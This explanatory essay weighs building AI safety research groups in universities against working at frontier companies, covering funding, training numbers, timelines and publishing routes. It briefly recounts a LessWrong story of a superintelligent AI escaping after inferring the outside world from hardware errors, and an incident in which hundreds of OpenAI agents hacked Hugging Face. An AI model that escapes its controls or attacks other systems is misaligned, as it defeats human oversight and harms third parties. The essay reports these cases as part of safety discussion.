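# The case for building AI safety research groups inside universities

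## The proposal and the people behind it

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction, as systems become more capable. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models, do much of this research, and small nonprofits do much of the rest. Some researchers want more of it inside universities, and propose that professors build groups of doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate) to do it. These groups would produce useful research and train people the field lacks. By submitting their papers to peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it, they would also help make safety an ordinary scientific subject. The main objection is that only frontier companies have the models, computing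 power and say in decisions that serious safety work now needs.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, has argued most explicitly for building AI safety research groups inside universities. People often associate three others with the idea: Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, both professors at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dan Hendrycks, who earned his doctorate there. These three have mostly built or worked in university groups rather than argued that others should.

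### How a university group works

A university group forms around one professor, who recruits doctoral students, supervises their research for five or six years and raises most of the money that pays them. A new professor usually works toward tenure, a permanent post that the university grants or refuses after about six years, based largely on published papers and the opinions of other academics. Tenure protects a professor who studies an unfashionable question, but it doesn't protect the students, who will need jobs from people who may think the question silly.

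Funding tends to come from several sources. When Russell was planning a safety centre in 2016, he had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, about $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), a grant write-up by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, gives these figures and adds that Russell had already committed most of the money or soon would. He had also applied for a government grant of $7 million to $10 million, but the competition was stiff and the decision was months away.

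A safety team at a frontier company has far more computing power than a university group and pays far better. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a long article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that the average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. But the company decides what its staff may publish. One former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. That is one person's account of one company, but professors do not need approval from an equivalent office to publish.

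Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research try to combine academic freedom with a faster pace. They have no degree students to supervise and no classes to teach. They depend on a small circle of donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it does the most good. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), is also the main funder of Transformer. Coefficient Giving funds some university groups too, so university groups are less independent of this circle than they might look.

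Many safety researchers publish first, or only, on research forums, which are websites where people post work without formal peer review. The best known is LessWrong, which grew out of an online community devoted to clear reasoning. Its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, focuses on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. To join, newcomers must earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators do not admit people just because they work in alignment professionally.

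### How the field grew up outside universities

AI safety forums and nonprofits came before the university groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and his essays and fiction drew many of today's safety researchers into the subject. According to the forum post *The role of academia in AI safety*, the early community put its effort into independent centres like MIRI because it thought academia was not ready to create the new field.

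On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, met three critics to discuss strategy: Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoc in biophysics there and later a founder of Anthropic. In MIRI's edited transcript (2014), Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that the problem was too hard for a small hand-picked team and had to become an academic field like string theory, with many brilliant people attacking it from different directions.

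Yudkowsky doubted that academics would do AI safety research well. He had watched people invent schemes for safe AI without asking how the schemes could fail, something computer security researchers routinely do. Karnofsky replied that fields often have this skill even when the individuals in them do not. Steinhardt said he was bad at criticising his own ideas and his adviser yelled at him about it. Amodei thought the argument was circular, because Yudkowsky was judging academics by their performance in a subject they had not yet taken up.

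The critics had the stronger arguments in this exchange. Yudkowsky conceded that he had only observed that others made little progress and had no theory of why. But he also worried about time, because he could not picture a world in which everyone learned how to build a safe AI before anyone had built a dangerous one. An academic field takes decades to mature, and nothing Karnofsky said about the quality of academics addresses that problem.

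They also disagreed about how to hand problems over. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description would be enough, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve at least half of a problem before outsiders could pick it up. By then MIRI was courting academics, mainly mathematicians, but its critics wanted it to talk to people who worked on AI.

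Academics were hard to interest in alignment. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them considered it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion." Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction was a taboo topic and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

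Some of the reasons appear in a second conversation, from January 2014, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. Muehlhauser complained that AI researchers would tell him human-level AI was 300 years away and then admit they had never looked into it. Steinhardt put more of the blame on presentation. One of the first things visitors saw on MIRI's website was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Steinhardt disagreed with it but still thought safety was really important. He advised dropping the controversial claims, pointing to the damage that badly engineered systems already do, and showing researchers a well-identified "next core difficulty" they could work on. He added that people tend to work on what they can evaluate, so a good measure of progress would attract them.

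In August 2016, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, the first large attempt to base AI safety research in a university. Russell was a leading AI researcher and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. The founding team also included computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan and three other Berkeley professors, among them the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. They proposed several topics, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people value by observing what they do.

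Open Philanthropy's reasoning was mostly about building a field. A centre would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about safety and perhaps move into it, and would let those already committed spend more time on the work. A well-funded centre at a major university might also establish safety as a part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy had the impression, from unfinished research, that successful efforts to build new fields very often paid for academic centres. But a good part of the case was about Russell himself. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks it cared about, and that reason does not apply to a newly hired assistant professor.

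The funder was not especially confident either. It recorded a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought the centre could spend in its first year, and far less than the $7 million a year he had in mind for later. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), which lists the figure as updated in 2024. The renewal shows that the funder was satisfied, though it was not a neutral judge of its own grant.

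CHAI is closer to several university groups under one name than to a single group, with postdocs whom Russell supervises, research staff and an executive director. Such a centre can also train researchers who go on to work elsewhere. According to CHAI's *Our People*, Adam Gleave was a doctoral student there from 2017 to 2023 and went on to found the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, while Karthika Mohan, a postdoc until 2021, became a professor at Oregon State University.

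The stigma has since faded a good deal. By late 2025 Saphra was calling safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and saying that academia had no shortage of students. Breaking a taboo is therefore a weaker argument for university groups now than it was when Krueger set out his view.

### Krueger's argument

David Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge with seven doctoral students when he appeared on The Inside View, Michaël Trazzi's podcast about AI, in January 2023. In the extracts that Trazzi (2023) published as *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions*, Krueger described how he had built his group. He found the word "agenda" grandiose. He had looked for talented people who understood machine learning, understood and cared about the problem, and would be pleasant to have around, then put them together to see what happened.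 The students chose and drove their own projects.

Letting students follow their own interests is normal in an academic group but unusual for work on an urgent problem. A company can put twenty people on one question, while seven students choosing for themselves will spread out, and some of what they find may not matter much. But each of them learns to choose a problem, which they will have to do if they go on to lead their own groups.

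Whatever those seven students discover, Krueger wants more academics involved because he thinks people will at some point need to be able to agree not to build or release certain AI systems. Such an agreement needs wide support, in academia and beyond it, and the "die hard people" who are already convinced cannot provide that alone. He doubts that anyone can fully solve alignment. Researchers can keep improving their methods, he said, but he did not expect them to meet the very high standard for a system that poses no threat to human survival. He thought most of the risk lay in how companies develop and deploy AI, rather than in too little research, because developers will still face choices between a safer system and a more capable one however good the methods get.

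He also thought that machine learning researchers and the people worried about extinction failed to understand each other. One of his examples was a story familiar from LessWrong, in which a superintelligent AI that answers only one yes-or-no question a day notices tiny arithmetic errors in its hardware, works out from them what the outside world is like, and escapes. Many machine learning researchers find this absurd. Krueger's intuition ran against it too, but he wanted to test how much a system can infer about the world from very little data, which is a question a sceptical colleague could work on.

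David Krueger has consistently said that technical work has limits. On the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page, written while he was at Cambridge, he called advanced AI an unprecedented problem of global coordination, in which technical research "is unlikely to play a decisive" role. He gave an economic reason in a December 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023). Safety is expensive, and it is a common good. Everyone benefits when a company avoids a catastrophe, so no single company has enough incentive to pay for it.

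If Krueger is right, a university group could be worth having even if its papers never rival those of a frontier company. But the argument supports university groups only indirectly. The aim is to have many academics who favour restraint, and a professor can try to persuade colleagues through talks and open letters without running a group. A group is probably better at this, because its members publish at the same conferences as their colleagues, review other people's papers and eat lunch with sceptical colleagues. That is an inference, however, and Krueger offered no evidence for it in the interview.

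Persuading professors also falls far short of restraining companies. The best test so far is the one-sentence statement of 2023, which Krueger initiated, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it, along with hundreds of other researchers. This showed that academics could be persuaded at least to sign a statement. But Krueger later testified in Canada that the world was still not taking the steps it needed to.

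### The other three, and where all four are now

Steinhardt has come closest to Krueger's position without taking it. On the Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt* page, he writes that a good outcome requires better forecasting, better tools, and "a community of researchers, engineers, and policymakers" ready to act, and that he plans to start with basic research. That fits a university well, but he is describing his own plans. His remarks in 2013 and 2014, made while he was a student and years before he had a group to run, were about how to interest academics in safety.

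In his January 2014 conversation with MIRI, Steinhardt said that his choice of problems hardly depended on whether human-level AI was 20, 50 or 100 years away, because the next fundamental issues were already clear. He said a ten-year timeline might change his choice, but he thought one very unlikely. He is still a professor at Berkeley, and since October 2024 he has also run Transluce, a nonprofit he co-founded that builds open tools for examining how AI models work internally, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025).

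Russell's stated aim is to change what the whole field does. According to its *About* page, CHAI exists to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, repeated that aim and described CHAI as embedded in Berkeley's main AI laboratory and funded by independent donors. The general case for academic centres came from his funder, not from Russell, though one would expect somebody with his goal to want to be in the middle of a leading department. He remains at Berkeley, where he also directs a centre on ethics and science.

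Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. His main contribution to this debate is *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts on how to do safety research within mainstream machine learning.

Krueger has moved furthest from the life he described in 2023. He left Cambridge for Montreal in 2024, and in 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to organise the public against the race to build superintelligence, under the slogan "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice". This follows fairly naturally from his own argument, since a campaign can reach more people than a doctoral programme. The change in his estimates of when AI will overtake people may matter as much. In January 2026 Krueger (2026) wrote that AI would surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless the world changed course, and called for an international ban on developing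 more powerful systems. A new doctoral student would need about that long to finish. Krueger remains a professor but is on leave for 2026 and is not taking new students.

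## Deciding between a university and a frontier company

Krueger faced this choice in early 2021, when he got a tenure-track post at Cambridge. *AI x-risk reduction* (Krueger, 2021), a forum post on reducing existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, explains why he preferred it. Many people working on the problem thought a company was the better place, and he accepted much of their case. Companies have more resources and require fewer duties besides research. They would probably build human-level AI first, and people inside can influence how they build and release it. When a reader asked whether someone on the winning project would have more influence than a professor, Krueger said yes, but added that it is hard to know which project will win.

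His first reason for preferring a university was training. He estimated that a professor can produce about 10 new researchers in five years, compared with about 3 for someone in industry. He called this a quick estimate and did not show how he reached it. His second reason was advocacy. Many academics view employees of big technology companies with suspicion, and companies do not support many kinds of outspokenness. He thought rules that threatened these companies' core business were probably necessary, and he did not expect the companies to back them. Tenure would give him much better job security while he argued for such rules.

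Krueger's other reasons were personal. He doesn't much like coding, has more ideas than he can pursue, and did not want a boss. He also thought that any technical research he could imagine doing would make only a marginal difference. Someone with a clear research agenda, and good grounds for thinking it would greatly reduce the risk, had a strong case for concentrating on that instead. His recommendation also depended on the university's ranking. He would have reconsidered his own choice below a cut-off somewhere between the top 50 and the top 100 in the world.

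The most detailed reply seems to be by Rohin Shah, since its writer was drafting a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, which Shah writes. Shah joined DeepMind after a doctorate at CHAI. He expected good research to grow the field more than direct mentoring would, because it opens up problems for other people to work on. Students could get mentoring from an ordinary doctoral programme anyway. He thought early research might well matter more than later research, and that he would do better research, faster, in a company. He found advocacy the most persuasive argument for universities.

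Shah was probably too quick to assume that any doctoral programme would do. Adam Gleave, the former CHAI student who founded FAR.AI, wrote *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* with Ortega and McGowan. Even he concedes that a doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety. The exception is a programme where other people care about alignment. A professor who works on safety therefore helps students learn which results matter for safety, which a good professor in another part of machine learning usually can't do.

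### What the training figures imply

Krueger described the effect of mentoring as exponential growth, so this comparison follows his figures for ten years. If a professor trains 10 people in each five-year period, and one of the first 10 becomes a professor and trains 10 more, the total is 30. If a company researcher trains 3 people in each period, and all of the first 3 become mentors and train 3 each, the total is 15.

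The university's lead has shrunk from 3.3 times to 2, because growth depends on how many trainees go on to train others. On these assumptions, the university route produces one new mentor every five years and the company route produces three. If only one company trainee in three became a mentor, both routes would grow at the same rate and the university's lead would stay at 3.3 times. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about what proportion of trainees become mentors on either route.

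Delay matters too. In 2022, after a year at Cambridge, Krueger wrote that it was a mistake to plan only for the most likely timelines, meaning estimates of how long until AI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. He suggested that perhaps nobody could do much if time was short, and that this case might be less neglected because so many people were planning for it. A reader replied that the short case was the more neglected one. If the field kept growing at its current pace, the total effort might be almost 1,000 times greater with 20 years left than with five, so one person's work would matter far more if only five years were left. The reader guessed that impact falls by a factor of about 10 for each decade of delay, while another reader guessed a factor of 3 to 5.

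With a factor of 10, work that starts *t* years from now is worth 10^(−*t*/10) times as much as work that starts today. Ten graduates who arrive in year five are worth 10 × 10^(−0.5), or about 3.2 people starting today. Three company hires who start in year one are worth 3 × 10^(−0.1), or about 2.4. The table repeats the calculation for other factors.

| Loss of impact per decade of delay | Ten graduates, from year five | Three company hires, from year one | University total divided by company total |
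|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Factor of 3 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Factor of 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Factor of 10 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Factor of 20 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Factor of 100 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The last two rows come from the first reader's reasoning. The factor of 10 combined a twentyfold loss, because more people will be working on the problem later, with a twofold gain, because the problem should become easier to work on. Without that gain, the two routes tie. Growth of nearly 1,000 times over 15 years is nearly 100 times per decade, which would put the company route ahead by almost two to one. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on this factor, which everyone involved was guessing.

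The sum also leaves out the research that students do before they graduate, which would strengthen the case for universities. It counts people who would have entered the field anyway, and there are more of them now that safety is a popular subject. If half of a professor's ten students would otherwise have found another safety supervisor, the professor has added only five. The same applies to a researcher who joins a company, since the company could usually fill the safety post with somebody else.

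Many graduates also join frontier companies. One reader of the 2021 post worried that professors who study language models might have all their impact through such graduates. These graduates still count as researchers trained, but training them supplies the companies with staff and does not necessarily build an independent field.

The figures also leave out the risk of not getting the professorship. Another reader pointed out that a tenure-track post at a top-20 university is very hard to get, and probably harder than a research post at a company. But the two paths differ by only about two years of postdoctoral work, so someone who fails to get a tenure-track post can usually try for a company one.

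### Whether there is time

Krueger wrote in 2021 that for someone about to start as a professor, a university starts to look like a clear win if human-level AI is more than 5 to 10 years away. For someone about to start a doctorate, he agreed that the threshold was more like 10 to 15 years.

His range is roughly what his training figures imply. If AI overtakes people in year *T*, three company hires who start in year one contribute 3(*T* − 1) years of work before then, and ten graduates who start in year five contribute 10(*T* − 5). The two totals are equal when *T* is about 6.7. If AI overtakes people in year five, the hires have put in 12 years of work and the graduates none. If it does so in year ten, the graduates have put in 50 years and the hires 27. The graduates would catch up sooner if the work they do during the doctorate were counted.

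Recent forecasts fall below that point. Krueger's own estimate in January 2026 was roughly five years. In September, Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that AI agents smarter than any living person might exist "within the next couple of years". If either is right, a professor who starts in 2027 will see few students graduate in time, and a student who starts then may not finish. Tenure would also come too late, because someone hired in 2027 would normally get it in about 2033, two years after AI overtakes people on Krueger's estimate. Until they get tenure, new professors who want to be outspoken depend on the goodwill of senior colleagues.

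The timelines objection is strongest against an undergraduate who plans to get a doctorate, become a professor and then start a group. It is much weaker against tenured professors, who can speak freely now and can move existing students and postdocs onto safety questions without waiting five years for new ones.

These forecasts could be wrong, and it may be sensible to plan for the cases in which one's work would make the most difference. Krueger used this argument in favour of universities, because he was pessimistic about short timelines and thought people had more leverage if timelines were longer. *Timelines to what?*, a forum post about career planning, draws on the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to argue that people have more leverage if AI is coming soon, since fewer will have had time to turn to the problem and those who have can target their efforts more precisely.

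*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away, and that direct work has the most at the shorter end of that range. Training people takes longer to produce results than direct work, so it presumably has the most leverage towards the longer end. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* warns that plans that come to fruition after AI has transformed society will probably be seriously disrupted. This may apply to a doctorate begun today.

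### Shorter training

The obvious answer is to train people faster. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors for months rather than years. According to Transformer, applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. So the shortage is more likely to be of places and mentors than of applicants.

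Gleave and colleagues say a doctorate adds practice in choosing what to work on. They want more "research leads", people who can come up with a research agenda, judge which ideas are worth pursuing and supervise others. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea to a mentor every week therefore learns much faster than someone who has to finish each project to find out. Gleave and colleagues think it typically takes about five years to become a research lead. They find that path unattractive if transformative AI is less than five years away and much better if it is ten years away, because that leaves about five years to use the skill.

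Gleave and colleagues do not think a company is usually a good place to learn to explore ideas of one's own, because managers there often set the agenda and junior engineers get little practice. This may be less true of some companies than others. When Krueger made a similar assumption in 2022, someone answering for DeepMind called it "mostly false" that leadership directed the projects. Gleave and colleagues also say that a good company team is better than a doctorate at teaching people to carry out research quickly, and that most people who contribute to AI safety don't need a doctorate.

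Others doubt that a doctorate is worth the time even for research leads. In *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, a safety researcher in a German doctoral programme complains that people spend months or a year on papers that mostly have no effect outside academia. The researcher is describing one person's experience and warns readers not to treat it as gospel. But Gleave and colleagues also think that academic incentives have little to do with real-world impact, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a student can resist those incentives.

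MATS or a good engineering job looks better than a doctorate for someone who wants to contribute within two or three years. If there is time, a doctorate is still the safer choice for someone who wants to run a research programme in the 2030s. A person can also do one and then the other, and a few months with a good mentor is a quick way to find out whether five years of research would suit them.

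### Who is left to supervise

A university group also needs a professor, and companies are hiring the people most likely to become one. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Schneier on Security, 2026) cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. It found that highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. This compares two extremes, so it doesn't show how many people leave, but the researchers most likely to leave are the ones a university would most like to hire.

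Money explains much of this, and freedom can make up for only part of the pay gap. The same essay cites studies in which companies that let researchers publish could hire them for about 20% less than companies that did not, but a doctoral student gives up far more than that. Schneier and Sanders want universities to raise pay for students and postdocs, limit it for star professors, and compete on intellectual freedom and public service. Higher stipends would help a safety group, but appeals to intellectual freedom work best on people who already distrust the companies.

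### Influence inside and independence outside

Krueger's argument about advocacy has held up better than his training figures. Companies gave their researchers considerable freedom at first. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure. From about 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind turned their research into products, they tightened limits on what staff could publish. The former OpenAI employee who described its review process said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than whether the work was sound. A former researcher there said OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

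Professors have no such office to satisfy, and some have chosen their subjects accordingly. Colin Raffel, a professor who once worked at Google, writes in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* that his recent work on the risks of AI is often "directionally opposed to industry". But working at a university doesn't guarantee this independence. AI is prospering now, and Bau (2025), advising doctoral students on the same choice, warns that academia and industry can be hard to tell apart in prosperous times, when money pours into university labs and professors and students keep founding companies.

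Company staff can say more than Krueger expected, at least in general terms. Benton writes that Evan Hubinger, his former manager at Anthropic, openly puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Company leaders have also begun to ask for regulation. When Yoshua Bengio briefed the UN Security Council in autumn 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave speeches that he found very similar to his own. These speeches seem to count against Krueger's prediction that companies would not support rules that threatened their business. But Bengio writes that the companies have not acted on what they say, and that they have given safety research a lower priority and kept racing to build AI that improves itself.

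That complaint comes from Bengio's open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He addressed it to "the researchers I trained" and to those who had trained on his work. He conceded that people inside the companies have vastly more information and resources than the public, but he thought that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. The letter's audience is also relevant to Krueger's argument for training people, because a professor's students can end up building the systems that the professor fears, though the professor may still have some influence over them.

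Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He would consider it a success if progress merely held its present pace, but he doubts that governments will be willing to ensure this while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants to show that outsiders can check. Most university groups cannot, because they have no more access to a company's unreleased models and internal records than the public does.

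The best argument for staying at a frontier company is that somebody has to work on the newest systems before they are released. Shah, who now leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, made a version of this argument in a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He expects to see problems coming, and thinks researchers can already make progress by trial and error on hard ones such as overseeing systems more capable than people. If so, people close to the models are well placed to find and fix problems. Wiblin objected that success with current systems is weak evidence about superhuman ones. In the incident Benton describes, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This partly supports both Shah and Wiblin, because the problem was visible, but only after the agents had attacked another company.

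Staff also argue that if they left, less careful people would replace them. Benton reports that many safety researchers feel trapped by this reasoning. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, describing people who instead accept that the race is happening and concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. If that is typical, a safety researcher inside a company improves one part of a system but has little say in whether the company builds it.

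In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It says some roles could do a great deal to reduce the risk and teach valuable skills, but the pay and colleagues can make it harder to think clearly about the harm. Seniority probably matters most. A safety lead who can delay a release, or whose research needs an unreleased model, has a good reason to stay. A new graduate usually has neither reason, and may never see the information that would justify a public warning.

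Most people who leave frontier companies are not being directed to universities. Benton chose METR. Bengio invites people to join LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. In October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, over ten times what Open Philanthropy recommended for CHAI in its two large grants. Experienced engineers who want to leave a company and start useful work the same month can move more easily to an organisation like LawZero than to a university, which would offer most of them a doctorate or a short postdoc.

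## Publishing at conferences or on forums

A professor who starts a group also has to decide where to publish its results. The quickest choice is a post on a research forum. The group can also release a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review, usually on the free repository arXiv. Workshops, which are small meetings attached to conferences, usually have more lenient reviewers, and authors can normally submit the same work to a main conference afterwards. Papers at the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, count most when a student applies for academic jobs.

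Forum posts take much less work than papers. David Manheim, a safety researcher who writes both, gives an example in *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*, a page that gathers his forum comments. Issa Rice guessed that writing a post on why some people study the mathematical foundations of AI agents took less than 20 hours, but logged 89 hours turning it into a preprint. Manheim thinks he spent another 20 to 60 hours on the preprint himself. He thinks a lot of that time improved the paper, because it went into further writing, diagrams and citations, but that the hours he spent on page margins did not.

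The moderators of arXiv also turn work away. They twice rejected an analysis by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, first as a PDF of his forum post and then in a properly typeset version. Hendrycks advised forum writers not to submit anything that had taken less than about 300 hours. But preprints show up in academic search engines. A consultant who used to summarise research for governments and companies said their summaries almost always left out work that those search engines missed. Appearing in them therefore matters a good deal if the aim is for officials to treat safety as a science.

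Conferences are slower still. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, a delay he likened to three years in the rest of the world.

| Route | Wait for a decision | Work beyond the research | Who checks it | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | None | Under 20 hours in Rice's case | Readers, in comments afterwards | Safety researchers who use the forum |
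| Preprint | Usually days, sometimes weeks | 100 to 150 hours more in two of Manheim's cases | Moderators, for topic and basic quality | Anyone searching the academic literature |
| Workshop | Often a month or two | A short paper | A few reviewers, lightly | Specialists at the meeting |
| Main conference | Three months or more | A full paper and replies to reviewers | Several anonymous reviewers | Machine learning researchers in general |

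A group can post a preprint and a forum summary while a conference reviews the paper, so readers don't have to wait three months for the result.

### Krueger's complaint

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger recounted conversations in which he had urged safety researchers outside universities and companies to publish at machine learning conferences as well as on forums. They first told him there was no need, because everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. He answered that people they didn't know might have useful expertise, and that machine learning researchers were getting more interested in safety. They then said they didn't know how to write such papers, and he suggested learning or hiring someone. Finally they said they were all too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger concluded that they lacked an incentive to publish, and that their funding should depend on "legible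 outputs", meaning work that outsiders can read and judge.

That condition would make nonprofits more like university groups, whose members already need papers to get jobs. Thousands of academics work under the same pressure, which led one reader to ask what the condition would achieve, but few of those academics work on safety.

Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing is a good way to build a "moat" around one's research, because newcomers have to ask about it and nobody more skilled comes along to demolish the work or do it better. He added that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives, only describing the effects of their behaviour.

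Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, thought people's stated reasons for not publishing papers were their real ones. In his view, either the papers were not worth the effort, or people exaggerated the effort because writing them is boring. He also thought an idea posted only on a forum is easier to steal. He is probably right about motives, but a forum post full of a community's private vocabulary can keep outsiders away whatever its author intended, even though anyone can read it for free. Kokotajlo later told Manheim that he agreed with Krueger that more forum writers should try to publish.

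### What a paper costs the field

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety using ideas from neuroscience, made the best case against Krueger's position. He distinguished three kinds of work: figuring things out, explaining them to people worried about extinction, and explaining them to the machine learning community. He agreed that somebody should do the third, but said that academics such as Krueger and the researchers at CHAI were doing it all the time, and that good ideas would reach other academics through them. He thought that for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would cut the other two kinds of work by half or more, especially if it changed which problems they chose. He also thought a blog post without the jargon would take far less time and have a comparable chance of reaching machine learning researchers.

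Byrnes wrote posts for neuroscientists and emailed them questions about their work. He was confident that far more of them knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time on journal papers. When he read a paper closely and contacted its author, the author sometimes told him that he might be the first person to do so apart from the referees and the author's collaborators.

Manheim answered that publication is a public good, so researchers who weigh only their own gains and losses will publish too little. Suppose that when a paper is published, its author loses *c* and gains *b*, and everyone else gains *e*. The author will publish if *b* > *c*, although publishing is worthwhile whenever *b* + *e* > *c*. This is a good reason to expect too few papers, but the research that the author gives up would have benefited other people too. If that benefit is *r*, publishing is worthwhile only when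 *b* + *e* > *c* + *r*, and Byrnes was arguing that *r* is large.

Rice's preprint gives a rough idea of the time required. At 150 hours a paper, or about four working weeks, a full-time researcher would have to convert six posts a year into papers to lose half their research time. A conference paper takes longer than a preprint, particularly if reviewers reject it and it has to be resubmitted, but few people write six a year. Byrnes's estimate therefore looks too high for the writing alone. It could still be right for someone who gives up an important question because no conference would accept the answer, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

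Manheim also argued that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly show that somebody has already done the work. He thought Byrnes was unusually good at seeking out critics, and that most people would do better with formal review. Early-career researchers without a doctorate also need something to show for their work.

Manheim and Byrnes disagreed less than they seemed to. Manheim recommended starting with preprints, which bring much of the benefit without the burden of review, and Byrnes thought a preprint could be a great choice in some cases. Manheim later wrote that there had been "significant movement" towards academic publishing over two years.

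### Whether forums are rigorous enough

In his 2022 update on life at Cambridge, Krueger argued that researchers could bring unfashionable ideas into academia if they treated them with enough technical rigour, and that it was much harder to tell whether less rigorous work was progress at all. Without established standards, he wrote, the forums had come to resemble a poorly functioning social science, where he had heard that "trends, personality, and celebrity" strongly influenced which research people valued.

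Daniel Paleka, a machine learning researcher, replied that people in such a community gain status by announcing new research directions and inventing terms for them, by using mathematics that impresses readers but yields no useful claim, and by winning the approval of insiders. He expected the forums to reproduce many of these failures soon. But he thought they might have some protection, because most people there believed the problem was too important to crowd out promising work for the sake of a career.

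Another reader agreed with Krueger about rigour but thought academic computer science had its own weaknesses. It is too dismissive of speculative and conceptual work, which supplies ideas even though much of it will be wrong. It also overvalues new algorithms and undervalues careful studies of how existing systems fail, which a safety group might want to produce. A third reader suspected that rigour leads to the dismissal of speculative work. People can see what a rigorous field has achieved but not the discoveries it missed by neglecting speculation. He suggested asking for clarity instead of rigour.

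Krueger doubted that an argument could be clear without being rigorous. People on the forums argue about "optimization", for example, and he thought their arguments would stay unclear until someone supplied a formal definition or described an experiment in detail. He also said that LessWrong users had endorsed arguments that were wrong because they relied on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be rational agents. Machine learning researchers noticed this and thought less of the forum.

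The most useful suggestion in the exchange was that the standard should depend on how old the idea is. Someone with a new idea can reasonably post a rough version to find out whether it is promising and what confuses people. Once there is a large literature and people keep misunderstanding each other, more posts are unlikely to help, and the field needs definitions or experiments. A university group could easily work this way, posting its early ideas on forums and writing papers about those that hold up.

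### Hendrycks and the machine learning mainstream

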